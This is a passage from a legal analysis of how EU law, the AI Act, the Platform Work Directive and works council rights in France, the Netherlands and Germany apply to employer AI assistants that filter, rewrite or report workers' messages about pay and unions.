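The Commission's draft treats "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, so a system that does only one of them is covered. Although the legislators wrote "and", this reading is more sensible than the literal one, which would let an employer avoid the duties by having software monitor workers and a manager evaluate them.

The draft also defines behaviour broadly, to include punctuality, obedience to workplace rules, and "patterns of interaction with colleagues, and engagement with trade unions". According to a footnote, whether such monitoring is lawful still depends on other laws. An employer that tracks who talks to a union would therefore have to meet the high-risk duties, and would probably be breaking data protection law even if it did.

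The Commission excludes monitoring systems that employers use exclusively to meet outside legal obligations, such as logging trades to comply with financial market rules, and systems that serve purely to keep people safe or protect company property. It also excludes tools that help a worker with their tasks and flag possible problems only to that worker.

### Classifying the tools

A plain drafting tool is not high-risk. If the night-shift worker asks for a clearer version of her message and nobody else sees the exchange, the tool has not monitored or evaluated her or made any decision about her job. The nearest example in the draft guidelines is a writing assistant that polishes managers' reports on whom to promote. That tool falls within Annex III because it concerns promotion, but it is exempt from the high-risk duties because the managers have already decided and must check the revised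 text.

The vendor of a general assistant must still be careful how it describes the product. In the general part of the same draft, the European Commission considers a tool presented as suitable for almost anything to be intended for high-risk uses too, unless the vendor consistently excludes them. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it.

How the Act treats **Setting A**, the block, depends on the type of filter. A bare list of forbidden words is probably not an AI system, because the Act's definition requires software that infers how to produce its output. Amazon's planned "bad word monitor" would probably have fallen outside the Act for that reason. A classifier that sorts messages by meaning is an AI system, and it checks whether workers obey a rule. If it exists only to stop payroll leaks, and only the sender sees the warning, two of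 the Commission's exclusions help the employer. Those exclusions are harder to apply to a classifier that blocks "workplace conflict", because it neither protects property nor helps anyone with their work. But if the software keeps no record and informs nobody, the employer can argue that it learns nothing about its staff and so isn't monitoring them. The case for high-risk status becomes much stronger once an administrator can see blocked messages.

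**Setting B**, the rewrite, is a drafting tool, and nothing in Annex III's list of high-risk uses covers changing what one worker says to another. Article 50 requires vendors to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the meaning. A rewrite that deletes "Who will raise it with HR together?" arguably does alter the meaning substantially, so it would need a mark. But only software would detect the mark, so neither the worker nor her colleagues would see it.

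She might also invoke the Act's ban on manipulation, which covers deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and she would have trouble showing that losing a chance to rally the night shift over a euro an hour in pay is significant harm.

**Setting C**, the alert, is high-risk if the software scans messages systematically and reports workers to HR. The employer's best defence is that the law requires it to prevent harassment and that the alert serves only that purpose. The Commission accepts such an argument only as long as the employer doesn't also use the system to manage its staff, which includes disciplining people over alerts. The employer could not use this defence for a category that flags union interest. A prompt log that only stores text is treated differently because storage involves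 no inference, and data protection law limits the employer there.

**Setting D**, the employer's answer about unions, probably falls outside the high-risk list. The Commission's draft places a tool that explains company policies to new recruits and answers their questions outside the recruitment entry, but warns that it may come under point 4(b) if it monitors workers or feeds into their evaluations. So the answer itself triggers no high-risk duties, but a weekly report on who asked about unions would. Article 50 requires the vendor to make sure the worker knows she is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not require anyone to tell her that her employer wrote the answer.

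A tool that scores the tone of each employee's messages is the clearest high-risk case, because it evaluates how people behave towards their colleagues. This is so even if a manager reads the scores and makes the final decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how employers evaluate workers, even when a person is formally responsible.

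### The exemption, and the exception for profiling

Article 6(3) lets a vendor whose product falls within Annex III avoid the duties if the product performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. The idea is that such systems do not materially influence the outcome.

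The vendor of a topic filter would probably claim the first ground, because the filter sorts messages and the Act's preamble gives the example of software that sorts incoming documents into categories. In the draft, the Commission takes the view that sorting is no longer merely procedural when it involves a value judgement or assigns a score. On that view, a filter that labels messages "compensation" might qualify, but one that labels them "negative" or "disruptive" would not.

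For the alert in setting C, a vendor might instead argue that the software only prepares HR's own assessment. The Commission would accept this argument for general background, such as a list of the relevant legal provisions, but not for an output that evaluates a particular case. An alert about a named worker's message is hard to describe as background.

None of these grounds applies if the system profiles people. Article 6(3) uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her reliability, interests or behaviour. Sorting staff by age is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement or prediction. Rating the risk of a customs shipment isn't profiling either, because it evaluates goods.

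A vendor could try to rely on the customs example by arguing that its software rates messages rather than people. That might work for a filter that labels each message and doesn't store the label. The argument fails once the software totals the labels by sender, because a dashboard showing that one employee sent nine "conflict" messages in a month evaluates her behaviour. Alerting an employer only about repeat offenders requires such a count, so that configuration is the most likely to lose the exemption, even though it seems more restrained.

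The vendor decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasoning, give it to the authorities on request, and register the product in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. In *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

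### When a setting makes the employer a provider

An employer can take on the provider's duties even if it did not develop the system. Under Article 25(1), this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the Cologne company's vendor states in all its documents that the assistant is for drafting and answering questions, and that customers may not use it to monitor staff. HR then asks the IT department to add a sentence to the standing instructions: "When someone complains about pay, shifts or managers, add their name to the weekly list for HR." The administrator sees this as a one-minute settings change, but the assistant now reports on how workers behave. By changing the assistant's purpose, the company has become the provider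 of a high-risk system.

As provider, the company would have to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights, test the system's accuracy, write the technical documentation, set up a quality management system and register the product. For employment uses, it could carry out the required conformity assessment itself. The original vendor must normally give a new provider the information it needs, but under Article 25(2) a vendor that clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to hand over its documentation. In that case, the company would have to document a model it did not build and cannot inspect, so its only realistic option might be to delete the sentence.

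The result would be different if the vendor sold "employee sentiment alerts" as a feature and the company switched them on. Monitoring would then be part of the vendor's intended purpose, so the vendor would be the provider and the company would remain a deployer. An employer therefore takes on more risk by writing its own monitoring instruction than by switching on a vendor feature that does the same thing.

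Many products offer something in between, such as a blank box for custom categories. If the vendor describes the box as a way to find leaked customer data and the employer types "works council" into it, the employer has a weak case that it kept to the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clear this up.

### Telling workers, and doing more than telling them

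A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. (Those logs record how the system operated and need not contain every prompt, so a short deletion period for prompts may still be possible.)

For workers, the main deployer duty is Article 26(7), which requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives that they "will be subject to" a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. The company in Cologne would have to do this before it switched on the alert in setting C. This is better than learning about a filter through test messages, as Microsoft's staff did.

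But an employer can inform people without consulting them. Consultation means the representatives can give an opinion and the employer has to consider it. Article 26(7) doesn't require the employer to wait for a reply, answer questions or change anything, and it doesn't mention the alert's categories or who receives the reports. A notice such as "We use an AI system to help keep our communications respectful" might satisfy it, although the night shift would learn nothing useful from that. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not require notice of the rewriting in setting B.

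Stronger rights have to come from outside the Act. Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do so, although EU regulations often prevent states from adding their own rules. *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the Act as a minimum standard and notes that collective agreements increasingly include provisions on AI.

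Spanish law already goes further than the AI Act. Article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute requires employers to give works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on whether workers keep their jobs. An assistant's standing instructions seem to fit that description if HR acts on what the assistant reports. The Portuguese Labour Code imposes a similar duty towards both worker representatives and the individual employees concerned. Neither duty depends on whether the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk.

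### The delay to December 2027

Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. The table gives the current dates, according to Cooley and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October.

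| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that supply general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk duties for employment uses, including notice to workers | 2 December 2027 |
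| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Employers also have a duty concerning AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they use. The amending law softened this duty. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), employers must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. An employer could use literacy training to explain what the assistant logs and who reads it, though the Act does not require that.

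Some systems may stay exempt for longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties will cover systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. An employer that buys an alert product in November 2027 might therefore never have to notify its staff under Article 26(7). The exemption may not last long for language-model assistants, since vendors often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could count as a significant change in design. An employer that gives an assistant a new high-risk purpose in 2028 should not be able to rely on the exemption either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them, so nurses at a city hospital could eventually have a right to be notified, even if staff at a private clinic do not.

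The case for the delay rests mainly on missing technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission requested these standards in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, after the original start date. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 EU businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause. Ius Laboris' *The EU moves to slim down* (2026), published by an alliance of employment law firms, adds an argument about competitiveness, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 finding that only four of the world's 50 leading technology companies are European.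 It also welcomes the extra time for employers.

These are good reasons to delay the obligations on vendors, which would have had to test and certify products against criteria that did not yet exist. They are much weaker reasons to delay employers' duty to inform workers. The Cologne company doesn't need a technical standard to tell its night shift that software is scanning their messages, so the legislators could have let that duty start on time.

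In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of organised labour to the new law's removal of machines with AI safety components from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to put substitute safeguards into separate machinery law. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot fill the gap in the meantime, because a standard cannot create a protection that legislation does not guarantee. They give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, leaving the driver with no record to show why.

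The comparison with office software is imperfect, since message filters don't physically injure people. But the complaint about records also applies to the delay in the employment rules. Until December 2027, a worker in Cologne whose message triggers an alert cannot use the AI Act to make her employer disclose the alert. She has to rely on the GDPR and whatever rights her works council can enforce.

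## Does EU law protect a private channel for workers?

The EU already gives people who work through apps much of the protection that the night shift in Cologne lacks. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) bars companies such as Uber and Deliveroo from using software to process their workers' private conversations. It also requires them to give those workers a way to talk to each other that the company does not monitor.

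Suppose a food courier in Milan writes in her delivery app, "Night deliveries pay a euro less. Who will join me in raising it with the company?"

### What the platform may not process

Article 7 lists data that platforms may not process with automated monitoring or decision-making systems. Four of its bans matter for the courier's message:

- data relating to private conversations, including exchanges with other workers and with their representatives
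- data used to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union, bargaining or taking collective action
- data used to infer sensitive facts about people, including trade union membership
- data on people's emotional or psychological state

If the platform used an alert like the one in setting C on private messages, scanning them would breach the first ban even if the software found nothing. Under the GDPR, an employer can argue that it has a legitimate interest in scanning, but Article 7 has no exception for legitimate interest or consent. Collective agreements cannot waive the ban either, because Article 28 lets member states allow them to depart from the Directive's rules on safety and consultation, but not from Article 7.

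The ban on prediction is stricter than California's new law, because a platform violates it just by processing personal data to make the prediction. But it covers only personal data, so it would probably not stop a platform from scoring whole cities, as Whole Foods reportedly scored its stores.

Article 7's rule on emotions is also broader than the AI Act's ban, which the Commission limits to biometric data. Article 7 covers any personal data, so a platform may not use software to label the courier's message "angry".

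The Directive does not define "private conversations". A courier's direct message to another courier surely qualifies, but a post in a forum that managers also read may not. If the courier asks the app's assistant to draft her message, the platform could argue that she is using a service, not having a conversation. She could reply that Article 7 covers any personal data "in relation to" private conversations, and that a draft addressed to colleagues relates to one.

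Software can also penalize workers for collective action without reading their messages. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court against Deliveroo, whose system had reduced couriers' access to shifts if they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Article 7 would not obviously cover such a system, because it neither reads conversations nor predicts strikes. Couriers would have to rely on discrimination law, as they did in Bologna, or on the Directive's rules on human review.

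### The channel itself

Article 20 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to let workers "contact and communicate privately and securely with each other", and contact their representatives or hear from them. A platform can provide this through its own app or by "similarly effective means", and it must not access or monitor these communications. The Directive's preamble explains that platform workers have no common workplace where they could get to know each other.

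EU legislators made platforms open a channel because couriers have no shared workplace where they can talk. *Caesars* did nearly the opposite, letting employers close their systems because workers could talk in the cafeteria. The EU duty also gives unions a way to reach people whose addresses they do not have, which IG BCE failed to win from Adidas. The channel must comply with the GDPR, so a platform should not simply give the union a list of phone numbers, but it could pass on messages without revealing the numbers.

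A platform could not use settings A, B or C in this channel, because software has to read a message before it can block, reword or report it. Setting D is different because, if the courier leaves the channel and asks the app's assistant whether a union could help, Article 20 does not stop the platform from supplying the answer.

The ban on monitoring makes it harder for platforms to prevent harassment. Article 12 requires them to take preventive measures against violence and harassment of platform workers, including effective reporting channels. Since a platform may not scan the private channel for abuse, it has to wait for someone to report a message, which leaves the courier who received it to act. Most encrypted messaging apps handle abuse the same way, and this approach at least lets a participant decide whether to disclose a conversation.

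Much will depend on what national authorities accept as "similarly effective". The couriers' existing WhatsApp group, which a platform might point to, should not be enough, because a new courier can join only if she knows somebody in it.

The two articles also differ in enforcement. Data protection authorities enforce Article 7 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest limit. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, so some authorities are willing to fine platforms heavily. Article 20 falls outside that regime, and each member state sets its own penalties for breaching it. A platform that reads its couriers' messages may therefore risk a far larger penalty than one that never builds the channel.

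### Whom the Directive covers

Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Articles 7 and 20 protect them whether they are employees or self-employed, and Article 7 applies from the start of recruitment. The self-employed courier who has no rights under the American labour act would have both protections in the EU. People a platform engages through a subcontractor must get the same level of protection.

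To count as a platform, a company must provide a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The definition excludes sites whose main purpose is sharing assets, such as flats.

Sending staff their shifts through an app does not make the company in Cologne a platform, because no customer is ordering individual workers' labour. A temp agency that matches people to jobs entirely by app might qualify. The definition also probably excludes platforms' own office staff, so a courier would have a right to a channel that the company does not monitor, but the engineer who maintains it would not.

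### Four states on time

A directive binds the member states, which have to write its rules into their own law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, but not Lithuania.

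Haász adds that about ten others had finished consulting unions and employers or had published a work plan. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on platform workers' employment status. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said it would be late. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had called on the federal government to present a bill before the deadline.

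The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it. A courier in Berlin therefore cannot yet demand the channel from her platform. She can rely on the GDPR, and German courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows, but they are unlikely to derive a duty to build a messaging service from a law with no provision on one. A courier in Milan should be able to demand the channel if Italy has transposed Article 20 faithfully.

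The Commission can take states that are late in implementing a directive to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive protecting whistleblowers. On the day of the deadline for the gig work directive, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

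Governments could also use the new law to weaken workers' existing protection. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some governments plan to do so. Article 26 says that the Directive is not a valid reason for reducing the general level of protection, but a government can give another reason.

### What Parliament wants for everyone else

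On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. Algorithmic management means using automated systems to monitor workers or to make or support decisions about them. Parliament cannot propose laws, but an absolute majority of its members can request one. The Commission must then answer within three months and explain any refusal in detail (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*). The employment committee had passed the request by 41 votes to 6 (Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*).

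The table compares the Platform Work Directive with the annex to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025).

| Subject | Directive, for platform work | Parliament's request, for all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversations | Automated systems may not process them | No collecting, storing, monitoring or other processing, except to meet a legal obligation or protect someone's vital interests |
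| Predicting whether workers will organise or bargain | Banned | Banned |
| Trade union membership | Platforms may not use automated systems to infer it | Employers may neither process nor infer it |
| Emotional state | Automated systems may not process data on it | Same, plus neurological states and cognitive activity |
| Information | Written details of the systems, the data they use and who receives the data | Much the same |
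| Consulting representatives | Before introducing or substantially changing monitoring or decision-making systems | For systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time |
| Private channel | Platforms must provide one and not monitor it | No equivalent |

Parliament also wants humans to make every disciplinary decision, and wants workers who enforce their rights to have protection against retaliation and access to evidence. Its proposed information rule would help the night-shift worker in Cologne by requiring her employer to tell her who receives data about her, including HR. In a survey that Parliament cites, fewer than half of workers said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation.

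The rule on private conversations is stronger than the Directive's, but it needs redrafting. Read literally, it would stop a company from storing a personal email on its own server, and the assistant from correcting the spelling in a worker's message to a colleague at her request. The Commission would probably have to limit the ban to monitoring, as Article 7 does. The ban on processing data about union membership is also too broad, because employers need that data to deduct dues.

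The exception for legal obligations could also permit the alert if employers rely on their duty to prevent harassment. Parliament could have prevented this by limiting the exception to scanning that a law specifically orders.

Parliament's consultation rule is narrower than the Directive's, which requires a platform to consult about any new monitoring system. Under Parliament's rule, a works council would have to argue that a message filter affects "working arrangements", because a filter does not directly affect pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time.

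Parliament called for equal treatment of all workers and for protection at least equivalent to the Directive's, but the largest omission from its recommendations is a private channel. One reason may be that ordinary employees usually have a workplace where they can meet, though that reason is weak for fully remote staff. A ban on reading private messages would help remote staff, but it would not require an employer to carry those messages.

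The EU also has limited power here because its treaties exclude the right of association from its social policy powers. The Directive relies instead on powers over working conditions and data protection, and Parliament named the same powers. This may be why EU law protects organising mostly through data rules rather than a direct right like Section 7.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission has so far agreed to address the subject but has not adopted Parliament's list. It is preparing a package called the Quality Jobs Act, and it began a first round of consultation with unions and employers 13 days before Parliament voted. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reports that 34 EU-level organisations took part in that round, 22 of them representing employers.

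The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. On algorithmic management, the Commission said it aimed to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred, and to protect employees from "excessive monitoring". "Excessive" implies that some monitoring is acceptable, and the summary does not mention private messages or union activity. The other subjects were health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), the legal form was still undecided in August, and the Commission might not propose new measures on every subject.

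The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a separate directive on AI and algorithms at work. ETUC (2025) called for employers to disclose how their AI works and what effects it has, for workers to be able to overturn AI decisions, and for mandatory union involvement in decisions to deploy AI. Union involvement matters most for message filters, because a union that sees the alert categories before the employer turns on a filter can object to "union interest" as a category. ETUC repeated its call for binding legislation in its reply to the first consultation (ETUC, 2026).

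BusinessEurope, the main employers' confederation at EU level, has opposed a separate law, arguing that the GDPR and the AI Act already cover these systems. Parliament partly met this objection by asking the Commission to avoid duplication and to test the effects on competitiveness and small companies first. The objection has some force where the duties overlap, such as telling workers about monitoring, but not on a private channel for workers, which neither law provides. The ban on predicting who will organise would also be new for ordinary employers.

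In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that an employer can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. They want the Act to ban the monitoring of union activity and to keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors. The second rule would weaken an employer's excuse that a filter category was the vendor's default. They also cite an October survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies and mid-caps used AI or algorithmic management.

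Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026. The proposal does not appear to have been published yet, so it is not known whether it will include Parliament's ban on reading private conversations. Even if it does, the Cologne worker may wait years for that protection. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until December 2026 to apply it. At the same pace, rules proposed this month would apply to her around the end of 2031.

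## When must a works council be consulted or agree?

The worker in Cologne may not need a new EU law if her colleagues have elected a works council. A German employer generally needs the council's agreement before it introduces software that can monitor staff, so the council could keep the alert in setting C switched off until the company accepted limits on it.

A works council may have a right to be informed, to be consulted or to consent. An employer that has informed or consulted the council may still act without its agreement. Where the council has a right of consent, the employer may not act until the council agrees or an outside body decides in the council's place.

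EU law guarantees only information and consultation. Directive 2002/14/EC covers companies with at least 50 employees or, if a member state prefers, sites with at least 20. Employers must consult staff representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation. They must aim for an agreement but need not reach one. Introducing an assistant that drafts everybody's messages may well be such a decision, though adding one alert category a year later probably isn't.

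### France: consultation, with power to suspend

French companies with at least 50 employees have a staff committee, the *comité social et économique*. Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code requires the employer to consult it on the introduction of new technologies and on major changes to working conditions. Article L. 2312-38 requires consultation before an employer decides to use any means of monitoring employees' activity, a requirement that would cover setting C. The employer must give a reasoned response to the committee's opinion but does not have to follow it.

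The right to be consulted has force mainly because the employer must consult the committee before it decides. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for labour disputes, confirmed that a judge may suspend a measure until the committee has given its opinion.

On 14 February 2025 a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, used this power against several AI applications that a company was running as a pilot. The committee had asked for a consultation several times, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a labour law weekly. The company opened one only after the committee went to court, and it kept the tools running in the meantime. It argued that it was still experimenting, but the judge found that all the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part, so the pilot was the first stage of the rollout. The judge suspended the tools until the end of the consultation,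 with a daily penalty of €1,000 for violations, and awarded the committee €5,000 in provisional damages.

Employers have more freedom if they really are still choosing a tool. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* describes how a Paris judge, on 10 February 2026, set aside a staff committee's decision to appoint an expert on Microsoft's Copilot 365. The company was offering the assistant to volunteers for four months and had not yet decided to deploy it. The judge also thought the effect on working conditions very limited and the predicted harm to health hypothetical. If the assistant can summarise whole threads, though, even a trial with volunteers involves processing messages from colleagues who never volunteered.

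Employers have also argued that AI is not new to them. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) dealt with two tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions. One of them, MedIAGen, gave staff secure access to commercial AI models and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024, and the broadcaster wanted to offer it to everyone. The judge suspended MedIAGen until the broadcaster had consulted the committee, even though using it was optional and some staff had already been using such models on their own.

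The other tool, Raiponse, was a chatbot that answered questions about HR, and the judge let it continue. The committee had given its opinion on the first version in 2022. The second version ran on a large language model, covered more topics and wrote fuller answers, but the judge did not consider it a new technology. According to its minutes, the committee worried that the chatbot's interpretations might lead staff to give up their rights. The judge replied that the old version had answered correctly only about 85% of the time, so the risk already existed.

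That reasoning is weak for a tool like the one in setting D. Older chatbots usually pick from prepared answers, which a committee can read in advance, while a language model writes a new answer each time. An employer that replaced an older chatbot with a language model to answer questions about unions could cite this ruling to avoid a consultation.

A Nanterre judge gave more weight to the consequences for staff when CS Group, an IT company, wanted to replace its skills software with two new products. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that the old software already used AI and that the new products did not do substantially more. But only two business units had used the old software, and the new products would cover all staff and supply data for their annual appraisals. The judge therefore ordered a consultation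 and suspended the rollout. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that a tool's effects now matter more than its novelty. On that view, an employer that added an alert to an assistant its staff already used would have to consult.

According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the Paris Court of Appeal held on 21 May 2026 that a technology counts as "new" if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. The case concerned a specialist media company that had regulated the use of ChatGPT and given its editorial staff an in-house assistant that could correct and rephrase text. The court suspended the tools until the company had consulted its works council. That assistant is very close to setting B, so French employers should expect to consult before introducing the rewrite, which the EU AI Act leaves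 almost unregulated.

Consultation may still change little. In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered two subsidiaries of the publisher Infopro Digital to disable their generative AI tools until they had consulted their staff committees. The journalists' union SNJ-CGT (2025) complained that management had switched off only two of the tools. In May 2026 the publisher announced that it would cut all 19 permanent sub-editor jobs and create five posts for people working with AI, according to SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026). The staff committees that won in court had no power to refuse the tools or the cuts.

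ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a union at RATP, which runs the Paris metro, began a formal dispute procedure over what it considered a failure to consult on AI.

### The Netherlands: consent, with a court to break the deadlock

Dutch companies with at least 50 staff must have a works council. Article 27 of the Dutch Works Councils Act requires the council's consent before the employer adopts, changes or withdraws certain arrangements. These include arrangements for processing and protecting staff's personal data, and for systems that are intended or suitable for observing staff attendance, behaviour or performance. Because a system only has to be suitable for this, the council does not have to prove what the employer intended.

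If the council refuses, the employer can ask a local court for permission. The court may grant it only if the refusal is unreasonable or if weighty organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council can declare the decision void in writing within one month of the employer announcing it or visibly starting to carry it out. The council can therefore still object to an unannounced alert once somebody discovers it.

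Article 27 clearly covers the prompt log and the alert. It fits the rewrite poorly, because an assistant can change a message without observing anyone. For the rewrite, a Dutch council would have to rely on its weaker right under Article 25 to advise on the introduction of an important new technology.

### Germany: the ability to monitor is enough

The table lists the German works council rights most relevant to an AI assistant, from weakest to strongest. It draws on the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the Works Constitution Act and on a guide by the law firm Covington, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

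| Section | Strength | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 80(2) | Information | Supply the documents the council needs, including those on AI tools |
| 90 | Information and consultation | Present plans to use AI in working procedures and discuss their effects in good time |
| 102 | Consultation | Hear the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void |
| 87(1) no. 1 | Consent | Agree on rules about employees' conduct |
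| 87(1) no. 6 | Consent | Agree on technical devices that can monitor staff |
| 94(2) | Consent | Agree on general criteria for assessing staff |

Section 87(1) no. 6 is the most important of these for an assistant. It covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "able to", as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains, so the employer's motive for installing the software does not matter. Workers cannot know what their employer intends, and a log kept for security today could help the company find organisers next year. On this basis, courts have given councils a say over an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet and a company Facebook page, according to Ius Laboris. An assistant that stores prompts under each user's name is a much clearer case. Routine logging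 therefore gives a German council its right under this section, although it is the safest course for an American employer.

However, the court regards the right as one of defence, so a council can resist or shape a device that the employer wants but probably cannot demand one. A council could not use no. 6 to obtain a private channel like the one the EU now requires for couriers.

No. 1 covers rules about conduct in the workplace. German courts separate these from instructions about how to do the work, which the employer may give alone. The employer can therefore require staff to check an AI draft for errors before sending it to a customer, but needs the council's agreement to ban discussion of pay in the company chat, because that rule concerns how staff behave towards each other.

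The council needs to understand the software to use any of these rights, and section 80(3) lets it call in an expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, but the two sides must still agree on the details, so the employer can dispute the choice of expert or the fee. A good expert would ask for the standing instructions and the alert categories as well as the vendor's brochure.

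### What happens when they disagree

If the council and the employer cannot agree on a matter under section 87, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and both must agree on an independent chair. If they cannot, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and then vote with the chair. The committee's award takes the place of an agreement, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in the labour court for exceeding the committee's powers. The employer pays the committee's costs.

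Co-determination therefore does not give the council a veto. If the Cologne council rejected every kind of alert, the company could go to the committee, whose chair might well approve an alert for threats of violence with strict limits on who receives it. The council could not call a strike over the result, because the Act forbids industrial action between councils and employers.

However, the employer may not act alone in the meantime. If it does, the council can ask the labour court for an injunction to stop the rollout or suspend a tool already in use. According to Covington, a court may also find that staff did not have to follow instructions based on the system. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held in *Mitbestimmung* (2021) that a council can have the unlawful situation ended but not its consequences undone. The Cologne council could therefore get the alert switched off,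 but the workers might need data protection law to get earlier reports about them deleted.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg and Microsoft 365

An early German ruling on a language-model assistant went against the works council. A global maker of medical technology had published guidelines on its intranet that allowed employees to use ChatGPT for work if they wished. They had to use private accounts at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim order forbidding staff to use such tools and requiring the company to take the guidelines down.

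The court refused on 16 January 2024. Under no. 6, it found that the company could not tell when employees used ChatGPT or what they typed, because the tool ran in a web browser and the accounts belonged to the employees. OpenAI might record their prompts but did not pass them to the employer. The browser could record some activity, but a works agreement already covered that. Under no. 1, the court treated the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) and Bird & Bird both stress that employees used the tool voluntarily.

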